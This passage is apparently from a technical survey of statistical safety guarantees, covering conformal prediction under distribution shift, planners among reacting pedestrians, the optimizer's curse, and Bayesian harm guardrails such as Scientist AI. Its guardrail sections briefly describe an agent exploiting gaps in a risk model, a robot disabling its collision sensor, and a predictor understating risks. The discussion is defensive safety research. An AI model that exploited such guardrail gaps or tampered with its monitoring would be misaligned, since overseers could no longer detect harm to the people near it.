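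Without new labels, engineers have to make stronger assumptions. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on new images using the classifier's own answers as labels. This counts the classifier's errors as correct, so the prediction sets come out too small. A second version therefore assigns random labels to images the classifier is uncertain about. They prove a lower bound on coverage that falls as the classifier's loss on old data and the size of the shift increase. The proof assumes that label frequencies stay the same. The table shows coverage in three of their tests, with average set sizes in brackets. The target coverage was 80%.

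| Images and shift | Old calibration | Classifier's own labels | With random labels added | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, strong | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| Photographs in 10 classes, medium | 52% (0.9) | 49% (0.8) | 91% (3.8) | 80% (2.3) |
| Photographs in 100 classes, mild | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |

The version with random labels usually improved on the old calibration, but it missed the target by 27 points in one test and gave sets almost three times larger than necessary in another. A user without true labels couldn't tell which of these had happened.

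Correia and Louizos start from the fact that one of the listed labels must be correct. The unknown true score of a new image therefore lies between the lowest and highest scores over all labels, which limits how far the score distribution can have moved. They weight the old calibration cases to minimize the resulting bound on lost coverage. Their main bound is on the loss averaged over all $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, so the loss at the value an engineer uses could be larger.

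### Eight prediction tasks during COVID-19

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how the coverage of conformal sets changed during the pandemic. Each of the eight tasks was to predict one field of an order in supply-chain records, such as its payment terms. Lee trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, on records from before February 2020. Lee used half of the records from February to July 2020 for calibration and the other half to measure coverage before the shift, then tested on records from after July 2020. Each calibration set had at least 35,000 records, so small samples cannot explain the results. The table gives averages over 50 training runs with different random seeds, for a promised coverage of 90%.

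| Field to predict | Possible values | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
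| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In a comparison using only 2018 and 2019 data, coverage fell by at most 2 points on any task. A company that had tested its models on past changes would not have expected the later collapse. But the calibration and test periods both fall within the pandemic, so the study doesn't show how much of the loss the pandemic caused.

Lee ran three standard shift detectors. The first compares averages of many functions of the data, the second trains a classifier to tell old records from new, and the third, an index common in credit scoring, compares the shares of records in different ranges. All three found a shift on all eight tasks, and the classifier's score was above 99.9%. The credit-scoring index flagged a shift at 0.002, although the conventional threshold is 0.1. The rank correlation between the detectors' readings and the loss of coverage was at most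 0.19.

This is because the five tasks about whole orders use the same six inputs, so a detector that uses only inputs must give the same reading for all five, yet their losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points. The loss depends on whether a model relies on the inputs that changed. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied mainly on the sales document number, and the old and new data shared almost none of these numbers. The sales office model relied on the sales organisation, whose values mostly stayed the same.

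Monitoring the models' confidence would have been misleading, because they became more confident on the three worst tasks. Lee describes them as "confidently wrong", yet their accuracy on these tasks rose by 1 to 12 percentage points. The scoring rule may explain the contradiction. A label's score is the sum of the predicted probabilities from the most likely label down to that one, so the top label's score is its own probability. When that probability exceeds the threshold, even the top label is excluded and the set is empty. Some of the collapse in coverage may therefore come from correct predictions made with more confidence than in calibration. A rule that always includes the top label would have kept coverage at least as high as accuracy.

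To warn of coverage loss before deployment, Lee proposes measuring the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important input. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage across the eight tasks. Adding eight datasets from other fields gave 0.85, but only one of the added datasets had a catastrophic loss. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43). One neural network had only 28% of its importance in the top input and still lost 78 points of coverage.

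The loss also depended heavily on the training software. On shipping condition, the original models lost 71.6 points, while a model from another gradient-boosting program lost 1.1 points on the same data. On shipping point, the second program's model lost 61.8 points and the original models lost 18.5. The random seed mattered too. Median coverage on shipping point was 89.9%, so most of the 50 models were fine, but a few failed badly. A certificate for one trained model therefore does not apply to a retrained version without a new test.

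Adaptive conformal inference recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but it made the prediction sets much larger. For sales group, the sets grew to roughly 340 to 409 of the 459 possible values (74% to 89%). Lee considers only the shipping-condition sets still usable, at about 30% of the 45 values. Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points on shipping condition and 16 on payment terms, but these gains come from a single training run and were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On sales group, retraining raised coverage from 0.0% to 2.2%.

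## When acting on a prediction changes what happens

Relying on a safety certificate can change the conditions it depends on, just as worn brakes or wet floors can. Suppose the engineers record how warehouse workers walk while the robot stays 2 metres away, and the safety margin calculated from those recordings lets it pass them at 80 cm. At that distance the workers step aside or stop, which they never did in the recordings. A planner can also undo a guarantee without affecting anyone's behaviour, because picking the action with the lowest predicted risk from many options tends to select one whose risk the model underestimates.

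### Planning around predicted pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner for robots and cars that move among pedestrians.

1. Train a neural network to predict each pedestrian's future positions from the positions so far.
2. On separate recorded trajectories, measure how far the predictions are off at each future step $t$, taking the largest error over all pedestrians. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a radius $r_t$.
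3. Plan a path that stays at least $d + r_t$ from every predicted position at step $t$, where $d$ is the required safety distance.
4. Make the first move, observe where everyone is, and predict and plan again.

Let $x$ be the robot's position at some step, $\hat y$ a pedestrian's predicted position and $y$ the actual one. If the pedestrian is within the radius, then

$$\|x-y\| \;\ge\; \|x-\hat y\| - \|\hat y-y\| \;\ge\; (d+r_t)-r_t = d.$$

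So the robot keeps its distance whenever all pedestrians stay inside their circles, whichever path it chose.

The theorem requires that a permitted path exists every time the robot plans. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) gives an example in which this planner classifies its destination as safe at the start but unsafe two steps later, which leaves it without a plan. The theorem also assumes that the robot's movements don't change the distribution of the pedestrians' trajectories. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this is approximately true of a car that drives cautiously enough not to affect people, but acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a robot comes too close to them.

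### The budget for a 20-step path

The circles have to hold at every step, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. Lindemann and colleagues therefore split the failure allowance equally. For 5% over 20 steps, each step gets

$$\frac{0.05}{20} = 0.0025,$$

or 0.25%. A finite radius then requires $(n+1) \times 0.0025 \ge 1$, so at least 399 calibration trajectories, compared with 19 for a single step at 5%. They had 2,000, which made each radius the fifth-largest error at that step.

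Splitting the 5% failure probability evenly across 20 steps is more cautious than necessary when errors at different steps occur together. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly will probably be far from the predicted position at every later step. If the failures at all 20 steps always coincided, the total failure probability would be 0.25%. In a test with simulated pedestrians, 498 of 500 trajectories stayed inside the circles throughout, a failure rate of 0.4%.

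Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the split by giving each trajectory a single score,

$$S = \max_{t}\; a_t\,\|y_t-\hat y_t\|,$$

with a positive weight $a_t$ for each step. The usual rank argument applies to $S$, so if $\hat q$ is the conformal threshold, the radii $\hat q/a_t$ hold at all steps together with probability at least 95%. Nineteen calibration trajectories are enough for a finite threshold, however long the path.

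The weights matter because errors grow with time. With equal weights, the first step would get the same radius as the last, even if typical errors grew from 10 cm to 1 m between them. Cleaveland and colleagues optimize the weights on a separate set of trajectories, since choosing them on the calibration set would break exchangeability. Over 100 random splits of simulated pedestrian data, their circles were much smaller than those from the equal split and covered 95.6% of trajectories on average, compared with 99.5% for the equal split.

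Whole-trajectory scoring seems clearly better when the calibration data match the conditions of use. But the equal split's excess coverage also gave some protection against other errors. If a change in conditions reduced coverage by 4 percentage points, only the larger circles would still meet the 95% target.

Lindemann and colleagues also ran their planner 100 times on a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close in one run, where the theorem would allow about five. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.7%. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this version of the planner. Each run had 60 planning steps, but they divided the allowed failure probability among only 30 because they had few calibration trajectories. They also used the smallest of several computed radii and let the planner relax its distance constraint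 when necessary. The pedestrians followed trajectories from the test set and could not react to the car, so the test could not reveal a failure of the assumption about reactions.

### When people react to the robot

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, using a prediction model that assumes he ignores it. The predicted region was supposed to contain 90% of his trajectories. When they calibrated the region's radius on pedestrians who did not react and then kept it fixed, the share of trajectories inside the region fell to nearly zero. When they recalibrated after every round of driving, the share also fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, and recovered only once the radius had settled. Leaving the region did not necessarily mean a collision,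 because the pedestrian moves away from the car, but it did mean that the prediction of where he would be was wrong.

Recalibration fails because the new margin comes from data collected under the old plan. Suppose workers stray up to 1 m from their predicted paths when the robot's margin is 2 m, and up to 2 m when it is 1 m. If the engineers always set the margin to the largest deviation from the previous round, it keeps alternating between 1 m and 2 m, and is too small whenever it is 1 m.

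A margin of 1.5 m would fit the behaviour it causes if workers then strayed up to 1.5 m. In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) call this kind of decision a performative solution, meaning the best of the decisions that are safe under the conditions it creates. They prove that repeatedly collecting data and choosing again converges to a unique solution if any change in one decision leads to a smaller change in the next, which requires the decision to affect the data only weakly. Their finite-sample guarantee covers each new decision only under the conditions that the previous decision produced, so it doesn't certify the rounds before convergence.

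Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee for every round. They assume that changing the radius by 1 m changes how far people stray by at most $\kappa$ metres. If the old radius is $r$ and the data collected under it call for a radius $q$, the new radius $r'$ must satisfy

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r'-r|.$$

When $q \le r$, the smallest solution is

$$r' = \frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

With $r = 2$ m, $q = 0.8$ m and $\kappa = 0.25$, the new radius is 1.04 m. Cutting the radius straight to 0.8 m would be unsafe, because people could stray up to $0.8 + 0.25 \times 1.2 = 1.1$ m. In the alternating example, where $\kappa = 1$, the rule cuts the radius from 2 m to 1.5 m in one step and keeps it there.

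If the data require a larger radius than the current one, a solution exists only for $\kappa < 1$, because with a larger $\kappa$ each metre added to the radius might make people stray another metre. The proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa < 1/3$. In the car simulation, this method kept coverage at the 90% target, and the radius settled at about 44% larger than the one calibrated without reactions.

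In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. $\kappa$ was 0.6, too high for the convergence proof but not for the safety proof, and the radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m. Even the methods that ignored reactions had no collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues think the other drones reacted little to the changes in radius because they had learned to avoid collisions during training.

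The guarantee for each round is that, with 95% confidence over the calibration data, at least 90% of the next runs are safe. If the calibrations fail independently, the chance that all 20 are good over 20 rounds is only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. To guarantee the whole series, engineers have to divide the 5% chance of a bad calibration among the rounds. The initial radius must also be safe already, which usually means starting with a very large one.

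### How strongly behaviour responds

$\kappa$ is the hardest number to justify. It is the product of how much the plan changes per metre of radius and how much people's paths change in response to the plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive the second factor from limits on the response at each time step, and these effects compound. A difference that can grow by 10% at each step can grow 117-fold over 50 steps.

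Engineers may instead estimate the factor from data, as the paper suggests. But the safety theorem assumes a true upper bound, and data give only a lower bound. The same problem arises with the slope limits for Gaussian processes.

People also make choices that no such limit describes. A pedestrian may cross if the gap in traffic looks long enough and wait otherwise, so a tiny increase in the car's speed can change the decision and move the pedestrian's path by several metres. No finite $\kappa$ is large enough to cover this. The assumption seems much more reasonable for machines whose controllers the engineers know.

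Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use this idea to calibrate safety margins for teams with several types of robot. Robots on the same mission affect each other, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore uses one score per mission for each type, such as the largest error of any drone, so 300 missions give 300 calibration scores per type, however many robots take part. Changing the margin of one type can also affect the others, so the allowance for each type is $\kappa$ times the overall change in all the margins. If no new margins satisfy the rule, the robots return to the initial ones, which the theorem assumes to be safe.

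In one simulation, six drones of two types shared a load. Cherenson and Panagou derived $\kappa$ from the equations of motion and limits on the disturbances, which gave 0.106 for one type and 0.324 for the other. No pair of simulated missions exceeded these bounds, and final coverage was 99.9% and 96.1%, above the 90% target.

In another simulation, ground vehicles and drones moved in formation around obstacles, with $\kappa$ set to 9.4 and 10.3. Values this high slow progress. With $\kappa = 10$, the 2 m radius in the earlier example would shrink only to 1.89 m. Because these values exceed 1, the rule can never enlarge a margin that turns out too small, so the robots have to return to the initial margins. But after the first update, the version without the allowance ($\kappa = 0$) fell below the 90% target, and more of its robots hit obstacles.

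### Choosing the lowest estimated risk

The second problem arises even if nobody reacts. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 paths, each with a true collision risk of 2%. A model estimates the risk of each path with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The robot takes the path with the lowest estimate. On average, the lowest of 100 such errors is 2.51 standard deviations below zero, so the average estimate for the chosen path is

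$$2\% - 2.51 \times 0.5\% \approx 0.75\%.$$

Its true risk is still 2%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of paths, and the probability that at least one path passes a safety check requiring an estimated risk below 1%.

| Paths compared | Average estimate for the chosen path | True risk | Probability that some path passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.23% | 2% | 21% |
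| 100 | 0.75% | 2% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 2% | over 99.9% |

Testing the model on randomly chosen paths would show no bias, but a robot with 100 paths to choose from would almost always find one that wrongly passes the check.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proved the general result that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased. The average disappointment is largest when the options are about equally good and shrinks as their true values move apart, as corrected simulations showed (Smith and Winkler, 2007). A planner that compares many slight variations of one route is therefore prone to overestimating the one it chooses, although the variations will share some of their errors, which reduces the effect. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.75, the gap between estimate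 and truth would be half as large.

More data reduces the size of the gap but doesn't make it less frequent. With 100 times as much data, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 points and the average estimate for the chosen path rises to 1.87%, but the estimate is still too low practically every time. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) makes the same point about optimization from data in general: the probability of an overly optimistic result does not approach zero as the sample grows.

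A common remedy is to add a margin for uncertainty. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) adds one when selecting strategies that must stay within a budget, because the strategies that appear to meet the budget are disproportionately those whose cost the model underestimated. But the margin has to account for the number of options. In the robot example, a pointwise 95% upper limit, calculated for each path separately, adds 0.82 percentage points, so the lowest limit averages 1.57%, still below the true risk. A uniform limit, which covers all 100 paths at once with 95% probability, adds about 1.65 points and averages 2.39% for the chosen path.

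A Bayesian model with a correct prior would also solve the problem. Suppose the true risks vary between paths with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points around 2%. The posterior mean then gives the estimate a weight of $0.25^2/(0.25^2+0.5^2) = 0.2$ and the prior mean a weight of 0.8, which turns an estimate of 0.75% into 1.75%. Choosing the path with the lowest posterior mean introduces no further bias, because each posterior mean already accounts for the noise. But if the prior understates how risky the paths are, the correction will be too small.

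The planner of Lindemann and colleagues avoids the selection problem. Its circles describe where the pedestrians will be, so if the pedestrians stay inside them, every path outside the circles is safe and the planner can choose the best one. This works only if the pedestrians' behaviour doesn't depend on which path the planner chooses. If engineers instead calibrate a risk score on randomly chosen paths, they lose the conformal guarantee when the planner picks the path with the lowest score, because that path is no longer exchangeable with the calibration paths. An agent that deliberately searches for a risk model's errors makes this worse (see the next section).

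### Safety predictions from imagined futures

Many robots now plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after a given action. By feeding its predictions back into itself, the robot can simulate long sequences of actions without carrying them out. The errors accumulate along the way. If each step adds an error of at most $\eta$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the error after $k$ steps is at most

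$$\eta\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ cm and $L = 1.1$, this is 57 cm after 20 steps and 11.6 m after 50. If existing errors don't grow ($L = 1$), it is 20 cm after 20 steps and 50 cm after 50. A test of one-step accuracy would give 1 cm in both cases.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, studied how this affects safety predictions. Their predictors use recent camera images to estimate the probability that a system will stay safe, such as a race car staying on its track, for a given number of future frames. In one design, a world model forecasts future observations and a separate evaluator judges whether they are safe. The tests used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and small physical cars that steer by camera.

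As the forecasts reach further ahead, they look less like the data used to train the evaluator to recognise danger. A fixed evaluator then loses calibration, and its false-positive rate rises. The predictor itself causes this distribution shift, which occurs even if the track and the lighting stay the same. On long-horizon tasks, the design still beat networks that predict safety directly from the recent images, so world models can still be useful despite the drift.

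Mao and colleagues substantially reduced the false positives by adjusting the evaluator to the shifted inputs during use. Their method needs no labels because it adjusts the evaluator to make its answers less uncertain. This can help when the evaluator is uncertain but mostly right. But without labels, the method cannot distinguish correct confident answers from wrong ones, so it should not replace calibration against real outcomes. They also add a conformal step that calibrates the final probabilities.

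Their predictors monitor a fixed controller. When a planner uses the world model to choose actions, drift and selection combine. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that errors can build up over imagined trajectories and that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In its hypothetical example, a robot's world model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. The planner selects that path, and by the time the robot sees the obstacle, it may be too late to stop.

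With five possible actions at each of ten steps, a planner has 9.8 million imagined sequences to compare. The model's errors on these sequences are far from independent, so the earlier calculation would overstate the effect. But if the model wrongly predicts that even one unsafe sequence is safe, a planner that searches them all may choose it. Engineers can account for both drift and selection by calibrating the whole system on complete runs in which the planner chooses the actions. The result applies only to that planner and that world model, because retraining either one changes which errors the planner finds.

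## Bayesian guardrails that bound the probability of harm

If a planner repeats one kind of task, engineers can calibrate it on complete runs. But a general AI agent might book freight and then rewrite the warehouse's software, so many of its tasks will not resemble anything in a calibration set. Some researchers therefore want a guardrail that uses a model of the world to estimate the probability of harm from each action the agent proposes.

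### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of such proposals. Each combines a world model, which predicts how the AI's outputs would affect the world, with a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that an output meets the specification, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

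For the warehouse robot, the world model might consist of equations of motion and a probability distribution for floor grip. The specification might allow a one-in-a-million chance per shift of hitting a person.

The proposal ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a learned black-box simulator to models formally verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for people to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels count as strong guarantees, and each requires either a proof or a numerical limit on what the verifier may have missed.

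Any such guarantee is relative to the world model. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, so a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and $n$ is 1,000, this bound is about 90%, even though the policy provably never fails in the model during those steps. The value of $\epsilon$ cannot be derived from the proof.

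They recommend building this uncertainty into the world model, for example by using a probability distribution over many models. The verifier then needs a rule for actions on which the models disagree.

### How an average can hide a correct warning

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose there are 20 members and the robot proposes a shortcut through the loading bay. Nineteen members put the probability of a collision at 0.1%. The other believes that forklifts use the bay at that hour and puts it at 90%. The average is 4.6%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows the shortcut, even though the true probability is 90% if the lone member is right.

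If all 20 theories really are equally likely, the average is a reasonable estimate of how often many unrelated decisions like this one would end in a collision, about 4.6% of the time. But the robot works in one warehouse, and if forklifts do use the bay, it faces a 90% risk on its first trip. A credible set and a confidence set differ in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues use the highest estimate of the probability of harm among the theories that remain sufficiently plausible given the data. Using the highest estimate among all the theories under consideration would be safe whichever theory is right, but if there are many, at least one will predict disaster for almost any action.

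### Choosing the plausible theories

The first version of the guardrail assumes independent observations from an unchanging process. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm estimate. In the committee example, it would use the lone member's estimate of 90%.

With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a larger product of posterior probability and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm. The theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough. An agent's observations also aren't independent, because the agent chooses its actions based on what it has already seen.

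The second version drops the independence assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. α is a cutoff for plausibility, not an allowed probability of failure. Suppose four theories have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and α is 0.1. The first two stay in the plausible set. The third drops out because it would need at least 9.8%, and the fourth drops out too.

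Let $P(\text{true theory})$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If

$$\alpha < \delta \cdot P(\text{true theory}),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for every action,

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}] \;\le\; \max_{\text{plausible theories}} \mathbb{P}[\text{harm} \mid \text{theory}],$$

where both sides also take into account the observations so far and the proposed action.

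The probability $1-\delta$ is over the observations that the true theory generates, so $\delta$ allows for a misleading history. The bound covers every action at once, so an agent can search for the action with the lowest estimate without invalidating the bound. The theorem avoids the selection problem from the previous section, provided the guardrail computes its estimates exactly.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

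Let $w_j$ be the current posterior probability of theory $j$, and $p_j(z)$ the probability that this theory gives to the next observation $z$. A star marks the true theory. By Bayes' rule, its next posterior probability is

$$w_*' = \frac{w_*\,p_*(z)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(z)}.$$

Since $z$ comes from the true theory, the expected value of $1/w_*'$ is

$$\sum_z p_*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(z)}{w_*\,p_*(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_*}\sum_j w_j \sum_z p_j(z) = \frac{1}{w_*}.$$

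The first sum includes only observations that are possible under the true theory. The factor $p_*(z)$ cancels, and each theory's probabilities for all observations add up to 1. So $1/w_*$ does not increase on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

Ville's inequality bounds the probability that such a quantity ever grows large. A gambler who starts with €1, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. In the same way, the probability that $1/w_*$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability.

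If α is smaller than this lower bound, the true theory's posterior probability is always above α. The cutoff for the plausible set is never higher than α, because the combined probabilities used to calculate it never exceed 1, so the true theory stays in the set. The highest harm estimate in the set is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

Bengio and colleagues also show that the limit on how far the true theory's probability can fall cannot be improved in general. Suppose the true theory gives an event on the first day a 5% probability, a rival theory gives it 100%, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If the true theory has a small prior probability and the event happens, that probability falls by about 95%, and no later observation can restore it.

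With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta = 0.05$, α must be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. Even when the true theory has almost all the posterior probability, a rival stays in the set until the data make the true theory about 20,000 times more probable than the rival.

When theories are not equally likely under the prior, engineers cannot calculate the right α, because it depends on the prior probability of the true theory and they don't know which theory is true. Under a prior that favours short programs, a 1,000-bit theory might have a prior probability of $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. The engineers have to guess a lower limit on the true theory's prior probability, much as users of SafeOpt have to guess an upper limit on a function's norm.

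### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. Each of the ten arms had a known list of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features were worth a point, and each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists was a theory. Each reward was the number of valuable features the arm had, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

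If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was approximately the mean reward of the best arm in an average episode. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps. The experiment was designed so that the agent's goal conflicted with safety, because the agent favoured arms with high expected rewards. Each guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold. The table summarises the results over 10,000 episodes.

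| Harm estimate used by the guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory's estimate, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent ones at looser thresholds, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Highest estimate in the plausible set | Few explosions and little reward with a small α, frequent explosions with an α near 1 |
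| Estimate from the version for independent data | About as cautious as the plausible set with a small α |

Even perfect knowledge of the risks did not prevent explosions at the 10% threshold, because a 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, even at looser thresholds, because an episode has at most 25 steps, which is hardly enough to rule out the theories that predict explosions. Roughly, if two theories disagree by one point about an arm's average reward, each pull of that arm adds an average of 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true one. Reaching odds of 20,000 to 1 takes a total of about 9.9, or 20 such pulls.

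With a large α, the guardrail allowed more actions but lost its guarantee, because for any α above 1/1,024 the theorem's lower limit on how often the estimate is high enough is below zero. In practice, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large α usually gave estimates that were too low.

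Intermediate values of α performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. So the agent was almost idle at every setting where the theorem gave a useful guarantee. Longer episodes would probably help, since more data would rule out more theories, but a real agent would also face far more than 1,024 theories.

### What the theorem requires

The true theory has to be among the hypotheses. Otherwise, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that heads comes up 60% of the time and that it comes up 40% of the time. The logarithm of their odds then follows a random walk, so the posterior swings between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other infinitely often. In other cases the posterior can settle on a wrong theory, as in the earlier straight-line example, and that theory may underestimate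 the harm.

The guardrail also has to compute the posterior, which is easy over 1,024 theories but infeasible over all detailed theories of a workplace. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior, but they expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate.

Once a network replaces the exact calculation, the selection problem returns, because an agent can search for actions whose danger the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list such loopholes as an open problem.

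Third, the data must record harm correctly. Suppose the warehouse robot's bumper sensor records collisions. One theory predicts when collisions happen, and another predicts when the sensor reports them. While the sensor works, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour the first. If the robot disables the sensor, the data start to favour the second theory, under which unreported collisions are harmless.

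The plausible set offers some protection here, because with a small enough α it will probably contain both theories until the sensor first fails. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This seems to be an advantage over averaging, which could let the second theory outweigh the warning.

The theorem doesn't limit how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict disaster from an action nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, but they don't prove that this would solve the problem.

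### Scientist AI

A predictor good enough to judge an advanced agent's actions might itself be dangerous. For example, it might understate certain risks because its training had rewarded the results of doing so. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI that is meant to prevent this. Scientist AI is the main project of LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded.

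The design centres on a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The training data present most text as something a person or organisation claimed, and only direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts. A web page that denies climate change would thus be evidence about its author, and the network has to explain that evidence without adopting the claim. Training rewards the network for matching the posterior given a fixed dataset, and never for what happens when people use its predictions.

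When someone asks a question, a guardrail uses the same network to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The safety theorem concerns the whole period of use. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit that the designers choose. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, for example from 1 in a million to 2.7 in a million. The theorem states that

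$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{training}}[\text{the predictor is dangerous}] \;\le\; C \cdot R.$$

Randomly initialised networks can be sorted into bands by training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. $C$ limits the factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous networks within a band. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, at most one training run in a million produces a dangerous predictor.

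After training, the dangerous share within each band is at most $C \cdot R$, which proves that the average over all bands is too. The probability is over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

The theorem is therefore only as informative as the case for a small $C$ and a small $R$, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. It argues that $R$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, serious harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

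The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the number could be completely different. If 1% of predictors cannot recognise slow manipulation, and this weakness causes all 10,000 errors, $R$ is at least 1%. According to an appendix, dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary widely with little change in loss.

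The argument for a small $C$ is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. This is plausible for predictors that deliberately steer events, but less convincing for shared weaknesses, which a network can acquire simply because some kinds of harm are hard to learn.

Researchers could refute a claimed value of $R$ by finding many dangerous networks at the same loss, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Sampling networks at that loss is also difficult, because a randomly initialised network will practically never have a loss as low as a trained one.

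### Safe according to the posterior

The definition of a dangerous predictor uses the posterior probability of harm rather than the real one. This simplifies the argument because the posterior is also the training target, and the data and the prior already determine it. The predictor only needs to get closer to the posterior, and more computation can help with that.

However, the posterior may not account for a hazard. Suppose a new floor coating becomes slippery in hot weather and the training data contain no evidence of this. The posterior gives a low probability of collisions, so the guardrail lets the robots drive. The predictor counts as safe under the theorem's definition even if the robots crash every summer. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

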